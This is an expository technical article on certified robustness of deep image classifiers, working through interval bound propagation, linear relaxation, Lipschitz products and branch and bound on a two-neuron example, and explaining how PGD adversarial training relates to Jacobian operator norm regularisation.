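# Adversarial training and operator norm regularisation as routes to certifiable robustness in deep networks

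## What a robustness certificate is and how it is computed

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network that somebody has altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. In the familiar cases, the network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels it after changes too faint for a person to notice. A defence that stops current attacks may fail against a better one, as many have. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give this race between attackers and defenders as the motive for defences that come with a proof. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, establishes that no change to the input within a stated size alters the network's answer.

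Proofs of this kind require a lot of computation for large networks, and the amount depends on how the network was trained. Some training methods therefore include the proof in the training objective, but adversarial training and operator norm regularisation do not. Adversarial training fits the network to inputs that an attack has already altered, while operator norm regularisation penalises the factor by which the network, or each of its layers, can magnify a change in the input. Both methods are meant to make networks robust, but whether they also make robustness easier to prove depends on what the proofs compute.

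### The threat model, the margin and the worst case

A guarantee has to specify what the attacker may do. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows every weight of the network and may replace the input x with any point x + δ, where the perturbation δ has length at most ε in a chosen norm. These points form a ball of radius ε around x, and the guarantee covers every point in the ball and no others. In the ∞-norm, the length of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others, and the ball is a box. Typical ∞-norm radii for small colour images are 2/255 and 8/255, which are two and eight steps on the 8-bit scale of a colour channel. In the 2-norm, length is Euclidean.

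A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's logit minus the rival's. The prediction is correct when every margin is positive, so robustness at x depends on the smallest value each margin takes in the ball. A certificate is a proved lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive for every rival, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

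Training works with losses, not margins, but the two are tied together. The standard cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where the mᵢ are the margins, and it grows as any margin shrinks. The worst-case loss is the largest loss over the ball. For networks of useful size nobody can compute it exactly in reasonable time, though one can enclose it. Every perturbed input that an attack finds lies in the ball, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss. Proved lower bounds on the margins, put into the same formula, give a value at least as large as the worst-case loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write this as a chain:

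loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

An attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that the network is robust. A negative certificate is also inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

Adversarial training works at the lower end of the chain. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, who posed robust training as a min-max problem:

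minimise over the weights θ the average, over the training data, of max { loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss. It starts at a point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if necessary, and repeats. An ordinary training step then updates the weights using the resulting input. PGD is not guaranteed to reach the maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight on which 200 PGD steps from 10 random starts fail to fool a small convolutional network, although an exhaustive search of the same ball finds an image that the network classifies as a two.

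### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to compare the certificates by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLUs (a ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0), and its margin is

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The data point is x = (0.5, 0), and each coordinate may move by up to ε = 0.3, so x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and x₂ from −0.3 to 0.3. The inputs to the two ReLUs are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. At the data point, both equal 0.5 and the margin is 1.

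We can find the true minimum by checking three cases. If both ReLUs are on, m = 1 + a − b = 1 + 2x₂, which is smallest at x₂ = −0.3, where it equals 0.4. If a is negative and b is positive, then m = 1 − b. Since a is negative, x₁ < −x₂, so b < −2x₂ ≤ 0.6 and m is above 0.4. If b is negative, m is at least 1. The smallest margin in the box is therefore 0.4, so the network is robust at this point.

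PGD finds this minimum in one step. Near the data point, the margin does not change with x₁ and rises by 2 for each unit of x₂, so a step of size 0.3 leads to (0.5, −0.3), where the margin is 0.4. With only one rival class, the loss increases from 0.31 at the data point to 0.51. The attack alone does not prove that 0.51 is the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause.

### Interval bound propagation

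The cheapest certificate, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues store the limits as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias c turns them into

new centre = Wμ + c, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The signs disappear from the radius because each coordinate may sit at whichever end of its interval does the most damage. A ReLU never decreases, so one applies it directly to both limits.

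In the example, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The centre (0.5, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and both radii become 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. So a and b each lie between −0.1 and 1.1, and each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1.1. The smallest margin these limits allow is 1 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1. Because this is negative, IBP cannot prove the network robust. The certified loss is 0.74, while the true worst-case loss is 0.51.

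The calculation combines the smallest a with the largest b, but a = −0.1 requires x₁ = 0.2 and b = 1.1 requires x₁ = 0.8, so no input gives both. Interval bounds ignore the dependence between neurons that share inputs, and in a deep network this information is lost at every layer. Gowal and colleagues avoid one instance of this by merging the last linear layer into the margin, which lets them bound the difference between two logits directly. If they bounded each logit separately and then subtracted, a neuron that feeds both may take one value in the first logit and another in the second.

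IBP is fast, requiring only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Li and colleagues found it fast enough to run on large networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, but the bounds there were too loose to prove anything.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the inputs, which intervals discard. It still needs lower and upper limits, l and u, on the input to each ReLU. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning it is linear over the whole ball, and the relaxation is exact there. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, meaning the computed limits allow it to be on for some perturbations and off for others. The method then encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0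 to 1.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into an algorithm called CROWN, which works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each ReLU that enters with a positive weight by its lower line, and each one that enters with a negative weight by its upper line. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a single linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at x minus ε times the size of its coefficients (in the ∞-norm model, the sum of their absolute values).

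Both ReLUs of the example are unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. The first enters with a plus sign, so its lower line applies; with slope 1 that line is just a. The second enters with a minus sign, so its upper line applies, (11/12)(b + 0.1). Hence

m ≥ 1 + (x₁ + x₂) − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.908 + (1/12)x₁ + (23/12)x₂.

At the data point the right-hand side is 0.95, and the coefficients add up to 2, so the bound is 0.95 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.35. This proves robustness, and the bound is only 0.05 below the true value.

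The bound depends strongly on the lower slope. A slope of 0 gives −0.1, no better than IBP. The best slope, 11/12, gives 0.358, which is still below 0.4. Keeping every lower line at once and solving the resulting linear program also gives 0.358 here. Li and colleagues report that no method that relaxes one neuron at a time can give a tighter bound than this program. They also report that solving it can take hours or days for one input to a typical network on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images), and that the radii it certifies are usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact ones. CROWN is much faster. Zhang and colleagues used it to compute a bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

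### Norms and Lipschitz bounds

A different certificate bounds how fast the output can change, without tracking individual neurons. The Jacobian of a network at a point is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. As long as no ReLU switches, a perturbation δ changes the output by exactly the Jacobian times δ. An operator norm measures how large that change can be. The (p,q)-operator norm of a matrix is the largest q-norm of its output over all inputs with p-norm one. When p = q = 2, it is the spectral norm.

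The Jacobian describes the network at only one point, but a certificate needs a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a whole region. That region is the ball for a local constant and the entire input space for a global one. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, the margin anywhere in the ball is at least m(x) − εL. Computing the smallest valid L is hard, so the usual method is to multiply the operator norms of the weight matrices. The product is an upper bound on the smallest L because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

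The example's threat model uses the ∞-norm. For p = q = ∞, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum. The first layer has norm 1 + 1 = 2. The last layer, with the single row (1, −1), also has norm 2. The certificate is 1 − 0.3 × (2 × 2) = −0.2, the worst of the four.

The absolute values of the function's derivatives sum to at most 2 for every setting of the ReLUs, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2, and the exact minimum is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. The error comes from the multiplication, which allows a to rise by 2 while b falls by 2 for a perturbation of size one, although no perturbation of that size does both.

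Switching to the 2-norm gives a positive certificate in this example. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, and the box fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, which gives a certificate of 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. But with d inputs, the radius of the enclosing ball is ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is about 55ε. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that, for general networks, products of layer norms give useful certificates only against 2-norm perturbations, and only if training has kept the norms small.

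### Branch and bound

All the certificates so far are incomplete, meaning that a negative bound does not settle whether the network is robust. Semidefinite programming gives further incomplete bounds, and averaging a classifier over random noise gives guarantees that hold with high probability. A complete method answers "not robust" only when an adversarial example exists. Branch and bound, the leading complete method, uses an incomplete certificate to compute a lower bound on the margin and also searches for an adversarial example. It stops if the bound is positive or the search succeeds. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no enclosing lines. The method then bounds both cases and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed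 state, the case is a linear program, which a solver can settle exactly.

For the two-neuron network, the linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.35 on the margin. This is positive, so a verifier would stop before the first split. Completing the splits gives the exact minimum. With both ReLUs on, the margin is 1 + 2x₂ and its minimum is 0.4. With only the first on, the margin is at least 1. The ReLUs cannot both be off, because a + b = 2x₁ is at least 0.4.

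In the remaining case, only the second ReLU is on and the margin is 1 − b. The minimum of 1 − b over the whole box is −0.1, but this includes points where a > 0, which violate the condition a ≤ 0 that defines the case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a method called β-CROWN, which adds this condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since a ≤ 0, the expression 1 − b + βa never exceeds the margin, so its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes 1 + 2x₂, whose minimum is 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 in every case, and it equals 0.4 somewhere in the box.

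Two neurons give at most four cases, but n unstable ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, which is reason to doubt that any verification method avoids exponential growth in general. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists, whereas robustness is the claim that none does.

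One half of the proof shows that a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the violating input, but did not show that any such input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

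The other half shows that a fast verifier would solve 3SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three possibly negated variables. The construction needs one hidden layer and one output. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs compute ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½), which equals ½ if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and is smaller in between. Each clause becomes one more ReLU, which outputs 0 when the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 when it does not. The output layer adds the sums for the variables and subtracts the ReLUs for the clauses, so the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The permitted inputs form a box, as in the ∞-norm threat model, so verification is hard even for this ordinary kind of specification.

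Approximating the robust radius is also hard in general. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Running time depends on how many unstable ReLUs the search must split and how quickly the bounds settle each case. Katz and colleagues handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs when dedicated tools could manage only one hidden layer of 10 to 20, largely because most ReLUs never needed a split. By the time of Li and colleagues' survey, branch and bound could handle roughly 10,000 neurons in an ordinary network, and training that favoured certification raised this to roughly 100,000 with no change to the verifier.

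The table lists the four bounds with the computational complexity that Li and colleagues give for each on a network of depth l and width w.

| Method | Bound on the margin (true minimum 0.4) | Cost grows as | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | −0.2 | l·w² | No |
| IBP | −0.1 | l·w² | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | l·w³ | No |
| Branch and bound | 0.4 | up to 2^(l·w) | Yes |

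The guarantees of "exact" verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Li and colleagues note that researchers have exploited rounding errors to make some complete verifiers accept false claims. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still had to specify a software version and a numerical tolerance to decide which reported violations were real. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won that competition.

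### Certified and empirical accuracy

Two percentages summarise the results over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The true robust accuracy lies between them. Both figures depend on the method of measurement as well as the network. A stronger attack lowers the empirical figure, and a tighter verifier or a longer time limit raises the certified one. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a linear program when time ran out, and counted every image still undecided as vulnerable.

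One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe shows how much can remain undecided. Its designers trained two small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, mainly with PGD. They took CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 1/255 and discarded every image on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, as well as every image that a plain CROWN-like relaxation could prove robust. For each network, they could still draw 100 images that neither method had decided.

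## How adversarial training penalises a local operator norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that under certain conditions adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the network's Jacobian at each training point. This penalty is data-dependent because it acts on what the network computes near the training data rather than on each weight matrix separately.

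The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard way of finding how much a matrix can stretch a vector.

### The network as a matrix near one input

As long as no ReLU switches, a ReLU network is a linear map plus a constant. Let Φₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU of layer k that is on at x and a 0 for every one that is off. For a network with three weight matrices, the Jacobian at x is

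J = W₃ Φ₂ W₂ Φ₁ W₁,

and f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ for every δ that leaves all the ReLUs in the same state. The inputs with the same on-off pattern as x make up its linear region. Outside that region the formula is only an approximation.

In the two-neuron network of the previous section, both ReLUs are on at (0.5, 0), so the Jacobian of the margin is (1, −1) times the first weight matrix, or (0, 2). Its (∞,∞)-operator norm is 2, the same as the network's true Lipschitz constant. The linear region is |x₂| < x₁. It contains the whole box if ε is below 0.25, but at ε = 0.3 the corner (0.2, −0.3) lies outside it.

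### The power method

If the attacker can move x by up to ε in the 2-norm, then inside the linear region the logits move by at most εσ, where σ is the spectral norm of J, its largest singular value. The perturbation that achieves this maximum lies along v and moves the logits along u, where the unit vectors v and u are the dominant right and left singular vectors of J.

The power method finds both vectors by starting from a random v and alternating two steps:

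forward: u = Jv / ‖Jv‖₂,
backward: v = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖₂.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales the result. The part with the largest singular value soon dominates. For a ten-class classifier on CIFAR-10, J has 30,720 entries, but automatic differentiation can compute Jv and Jᵀu without forming J. Each product takes roughly as much computation as a pass through the network.

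For example, the matrix J with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 2. Starting from v = (0.28, 0.96), the estimate ‖Jv‖₂ is 1.11, and it rises to 1.65, 1.97 and 1.998 after one, two and three rounds of power iteration.

Roth and colleagues turn this into a penalty by adding (λ/2)σ² to the loss at each training point. They also give a version that needs only v and two evaluations of the network:

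(λ/2) ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂².

If x + εv lies in the linear region, the difference inside the norm is exactly εJv, so the two penalties agree up to a factor of ε². They found the difference version slightly more stable numerically. It already resembles adversarial training, since it runs the network on a perturbed input and penalises the change in the logits. It takes as much computation as PGD training with the same number of rounds.

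### Other norms

The spectral norm suits a threat model in the 2-norm. For other choices of norm, the penalty uses the (p,q)-operator norm of J,

max { ‖Jv‖_q : ‖v‖_p = 1 }.

Gradient ascent on v can search for this maximum. The gradient of ‖Jv‖_q is Jᵀu, where u depends on Jv and q. For q = 2, u is Jv rescaled to length one, as before. For q = 1, u contains the signs of the entries of Jv. For q = ∞, u has a single nonzero entry, +1 or −1, at the position where Jv is largest in absolute value (tied entries share the weight).

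Each update adds α times Jᵀu to v, where α is the step size, and projects the sum back onto the vectors with p-norm one. As α tends to infinity, the old v no longer affects the result, and the new v is the vector of p-norm one that has the largest inner product with Jᵀu. For p = 2 this is Jᵀu rescaled, for p = ∞ it is the vector of signs of Jᵀu, and for p = 1 it is a single ±1 at the entry of Jᵀu that is largest in absolute value. With p = q = 2, the iteration reduces to the power method.

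### PGD takes the same steps

An attacker can use PGD to maximise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖_q, the distance between the logits at the perturbed input x′ and at x. By the chain rule, each PGD step also consists of a forward and a backward pass.

| Step | Operator norm iteration | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Compute J(x)v | Compute f(x′) − f(x) |
| Direction in the logits | Obtain u by the rule for q | Obtain u by the rule for q |
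| Backward pass | Compute J(x)ᵀu | Compute J(x′)ᵀu |
| Direction in the input | Obtain v by the rule for p | Obtain v by the rule for p |
| Update | Keep v | Move x′ to x′ + αv, then project onto the ball |

The algorithms differ because PGD uses the Jacobian at x′ instead of x, and because x′ depends on earlier steps. The two Jacobians are equal if the whole ball lies inside the linear region containing x. The dependence on earlier steps disappears as α tends to infinity, because each step then lands far outside the ball and the projection brings the point back to x + εv, wherever the step began. The change in the logits becomes εJ(x)v, which has the same direction as J(x)v, so from then on both algorithms compute the same u and v in every round.

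The training objectives are also equivalent. Inside the linear region, the largest possible change in the logits is ε times the (p,q)-norm of J, so adding λ times that change to the loss is the same as adding λε times the norm.

Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues accordingly equates PGD adversarial training with data-dependent (p,q)-operator norm regularisation, in its power-method form, on four conditions:

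- the ball of radius ε around x lies inside one linear region;
- the step size α tends to infinity;
- the attack maximises the q-norm of the change in the logits;
- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

The projection restricts p to 1, 2 or ∞. PGD converts the gradient into a direction using the rule for p, and projecting an infinitely long step onto the ball applies the same rule again. The second application leaves the direction unchanged for these three values of p but changes it for others.

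The objective in the theorem adds the attack term to the ordinary loss on the clean input. The min-max training of Madry and colleagues minimises the classification loss only at the perturbed input.

### An estimate from below

The theorem shows that the two iterations produce the same vectors, but it does not guarantee that either reaches the true norm. Computing the (2,1)-, (∞,1)- and (∞,2)-norms of a general matrix is NP-hard, and Roth and colleagues used the (∞,2)-norm in their experiments with ∞-norm attacks. The hardness applies to matrices that grow in both dimensions. With only ten logits, one could find the (2,1)- and (∞,1)-norms exactly by trying all 1,024 sign vectors u, but neither PGD nor the power method does this.

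The iteration can also fail where the exact answer is easy to compute. The (2,∞)-norm is the largest 2-norm of any row, which is 2 for the diagonal matrix above. If the iteration starts again from v = (0.28, 0.96), then Jv = (0.56, 0.96). The second entry is larger, so the rule for q = ∞ gives u = (0, 1). The backward pass then gives v = (0, 1), and every later round repeats these vectors and gives an estimate of 1 instead of 2. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, use this matrix to show that a random Gaussian start gives the wrong answer with probability at least 0.295. The method also failed to converge in their tests on the Jacobian of a wide residual network (a common image classifier) trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

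An error of this kind always makes the estimate too low, because every v in the iteration has p-norm one and so ‖Jv‖_q cannot exceed the true norm. The loss under attack is likewise a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate requires an upper bound that holds over the whole ball.

### Cross-entropy attacks

Most adversarial training maximises the cross-entropy loss, which the theorem does not cover. The backward pass is unchanged, but u now comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. That gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. It points away from the correct class and towards the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. Inside a linear region, further steps change u only by changing the probabilities, so u need not approach the dominant left singular vector.

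This can lead to a different attack, because the perturbation that moves the logits furthest does not always lower the margin most. Suppose the diagonal matrix above is the Jacobian of two logits and the second class is correct. A unit step along the dominant singular vector (1, 0) moves the logits by 2 and lowers the margin by 2. A cross-entropy attack moves along (2, −1)/√5, which moves the logits by only 1.84 but lowers the margin by 2.24. In the extreme case where all rows of the Jacobian are equal, every logit shifts by the same amount, so no perturbation inside the region changes any margin, even though the operator norm may be huge.

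*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) reports a related finding for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another and can replace differential equation solvers. The damage from attacks tracked a measure of how fast the error grows more closely than the operator norm did, especially for small ε.

A small norm still limits cross-entropy attacks. If the logits move by a distance d in the 2-norm, the cross-entropy loss changes by at most √2·d. Inside the linear region, a perturbation of length ε therefore raises the loss by at most √2·ε·σ. The converse fails because a network can resist cross-entropy attacks and still have a large Jacobian norm in directions that do not change the margins.

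Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, derive penalties from the same constant. They expand the loss to first order and bound its increase under a 2-norm attack by

½ε + ½εL²‖J‖_F²,

where L ≤ √2 for cross-entropy and ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For ∞-norm attacks, they bound the increase by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and much easier to compute, but it also penalises directions that the worst perturbation does not use. Because the expansion drops higher-order terms, these are only approximate upper bounds and prove nothing about a network that is not linear over the ball. In experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wu and Li found that minimising the penalised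 loss also reduced the loss under attack.

### One-step attacks and input-gradient penalties

One form of adversarial training uses less computation by perturbing each input with a single gradient step. A closely related method penalises the norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Both need only one backward pass, with u taken from the loss. Roth and colleagues point out that this amounts to a single step of the power method. A single step generally approximates the dominant singular vector poorly, which they believe explains why neither method protects well against iterative attacks.

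This explanation is incomplete. With only one rival class, u always points from the correct class to the rival, so one step finds the worst perturbation inside the linear region. This is why PGD needed only one step on the two-neuron network. With more classes, extra steps let the attack find a rival class that is easier to reach. In a real network, they also let it use Jacobians at points away from x, which the power method at x does not do. Wu and Li note that input-gradient penalties have a further weakness, because when the loss is small its gradient is small too, even if the network's Jacobian is large.

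Experiments on input-gradient penalties have given mixed results. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported that the penalties were competitive with multi-step adversarial training at a fraction of the training time, though earlier results had been weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the disagreement to the activation function. They penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient on unperturbed ImageNet images and compared this with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 in the ∞-norm under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. GeLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

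| Network | Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | Smooth | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 | GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |

On the Swin transformer, each batch took about 63% as long with the penalty as with adversarial training. The same one-step penalty came close to adversarial training on smooth networks but failed on the ReLU network, so the number of power steps cannot be the main reason for the failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of a ReLU network, which jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Gradient descent on a penalty that contains this gradient is therefore not guaranteed to work.

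The number of steps may account for part of the remaining gap. On the Swin transformer, the gap grew from 0.42 percentage points at ε = 1/255 to 4.54 at 4/255, as expected of a penalty that uses only the derivative at x. But the adversarially trained network was trained only at 4/255, and training at a smaller radius might have improved its accuracy at that radius.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested the correspondence in conditions that their theorem does not cover. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a WRN-28-10 wide residual network on CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, the attack maximised cross-entropy in ten steps of size ε/5. For each norm, they set ε to the smallest value at which the attack fooled an ordinary network on almost every input, which was 1.75 in the 2-norm and 8/255 in the ∞-norm. Balls of these sizes extend well beyond a single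 linear region. Of these departures from the theorem, the finite step size probably matters least, because in a separate test robustness rose with the step size at first and then stayed level even for very large steps.

To make the comparison fair, they tuned the strength of each penalty until clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. The layer-wise penalty in the table penalises the spectral norm of every weight matrix, regardless of the data.

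| Training method | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, 2-norm | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Data-dependent spectral norm | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ∞-norm | 82.9% | – |
| Data-dependent (∞,2)-norm | 83.0% | – |
| Layer-wise spectral norm | 81.5% | – |

To see how training affected the Jacobian of the last hidden layer (not the logits), they computed all its singular values at 200 test images and at attacked versions of the same images. Compared with standard training, adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both reduced the singular values considerably, while the layer-wise penalty barely changed them.

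They also measured the angle between the attack's perturbations and the singular vectors. In every trained network, but not in one with random weights, the perturbations aligned most strongly with the dominant singular vector and less with those with smaller singular values. These attacks maximised cross-entropy, so maximising the loss that practitioners use seems to give directions close to the one in the theorem. The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew and the network became less linear.

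The networks trained with the data-dependent penalty were also as accurate under a ten-step PGD attack as the adversarially trained ones, across the range of ε and for both architectures. Both methods did far better than standard training, while the layer-wise penalty helped little. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern for ∞-norm attacks on the seven-layer network and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

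These figures are all empirical robust accuracies. Roth and colleagues checked that their conclusions held with more attack steps, but they did not certify any of the networks. Two networks that resist the same attack equally well can differ in how much a verifier can prove about their robustness.

The match may also result partly from how they implemented the penalty. They list the same ε for the data-dependent penalty as for the attack, which suggests that they used the version with f(x + εv) − f(x). At ε = 1.75, this version compares the network's outputs at two distant points, and x + εv will usually lie in a different linear region from x. This makes the penalty closer to adversarial training than a penalty on the Jacobian at x alone. It may also be why the penalty worked on ReLU networks, where the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues failed.

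Tsyganov and colleagues later compared several Jacobian penalties and found much smaller benefits. They trained wide residual networks with these penalties and attacked them with two PGD steps. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.0% with a spectral norm penalty, and 23.4% with a penalty on the largest effect that any single input coordinate has on the logits. In the notation used here, that largest effect is the (1,2)-norm, which the theorem pairs with attacks bounded in the 1-norm.

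These results do not contradict those of Roth and colleagues, because the penalties seem to have been mild. On CIFAR-100, the spectral penalty left clean accuracy at about 76%, whereas Roth and colleagues' seven-layer network lost nine percentage points of clean accuracy. Tsyganov and colleagues also did not compare their networks with an adversarially trained one. But their results do show that penalising the spectral norm of the Jacobian does not by itself make a network comparably robust to an adversarially trained one.

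### Linearity on and off the data

The theorem can be a good approximation at realistic values of ε only if the network is nearly linear over the ball. Roth and colleagues tested this by comparing the last hidden layer at x + z with its linear prediction from x, for perturbations z of increasing size in random and adversarial directions. After adversarial training or training with the data-dependent penalty, the prediction stayed accurate up to about the ε used in training, and the largest singular value of the Jacobian stayed low. With standard training, the prediction became inaccurate at smaller distances, and the singular value rose steeply with distance from x.

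The condition on ε was also a main concern for the NeurIPS reviewers of *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2020). One reviewer accepted the linearity measurements as an answer. Another objected that the condition would have to hold throughout training, which is unrealistic, and asked for the same measurements during training. The published plots show only networks that have finished training. Roth and colleagues started the penalised networks from an already trained standard network. Standard networks were the least linear in their tests, so the theorem describes the end of training better than the beginning.

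A version of the theorem that allows ReLUs to switch would answer this objection, but Roth and colleagues consider it hard to prove because the effect of each switch depends on the weights and on which other ReLUs are on. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) instead bounds the gap between 2-norm adversarial training and an explicitly regularised problem as training proceeds.

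Roth and colleagues also measured the share of ReLUs that keep their state when random noise is added to the input. Compared with standard training, both adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty raised this share around test images, but neither had any effect around points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Both methods thus enlarge the linear regions only near the data. With fewer switching ReLUs, a verifier could avoid many case splits, but only if its own bounds can prove that those ReLUs keep their state throughout the perturbation ball, which random noise only samples.

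## Why a small norm at a data point is not yet a certificate

Adversarial training and Jacobian penalties both keep a network's slope small at the training points, and under the conditions of Roth and colleagues' theorem they do so in the same way. If the slope is small at x, the margin falls slowly as the input begins to move away from x. But the slope may be much larger a short distance away, and a certificate has to cover every point in the ball around x.

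### Four measures of slope

The gradient ∇m of a margin is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. If the Jacobian has spectral norm σ, the gradient has Euclidean length at most √2·σ. The dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇m‖*, is the most that a perturbation of size one can change a linear function with that gradient. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if perturbations are measured in the ∞-norm, and the gradient's Euclidean length if they are measured in the 2-norm.

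Four quantities measure how steep the margin is, in increasing order:

1. the dual norm of the gradient at x;
2. the maximum of that norm over the ball;
3. an upper bound on the maximum that a computer can find in reasonable time;
4. the product of the operator norms of the layers.

The first two depend only on the function that the network computes, while the other two also depend on its weights. All except the norm at x give a certificate. The reason is an inequality that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, derive by following the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change is the integral of the slope along the line:

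m(x + δ) = m(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ) · δ dt.

Each product inside the integral is at least −ε‖∇m(x + tδ)‖*, and every point on the line lies in the ball. Hence

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ε · max { ‖∇m(x′)‖* : x′ in the ball }.

The inequality stays true if the maximum is replaced by anything larger, so the third and fourth quantities also give valid certificates. The norm at x is at most the maximum, so using it in the formula can give a bound that is too high.

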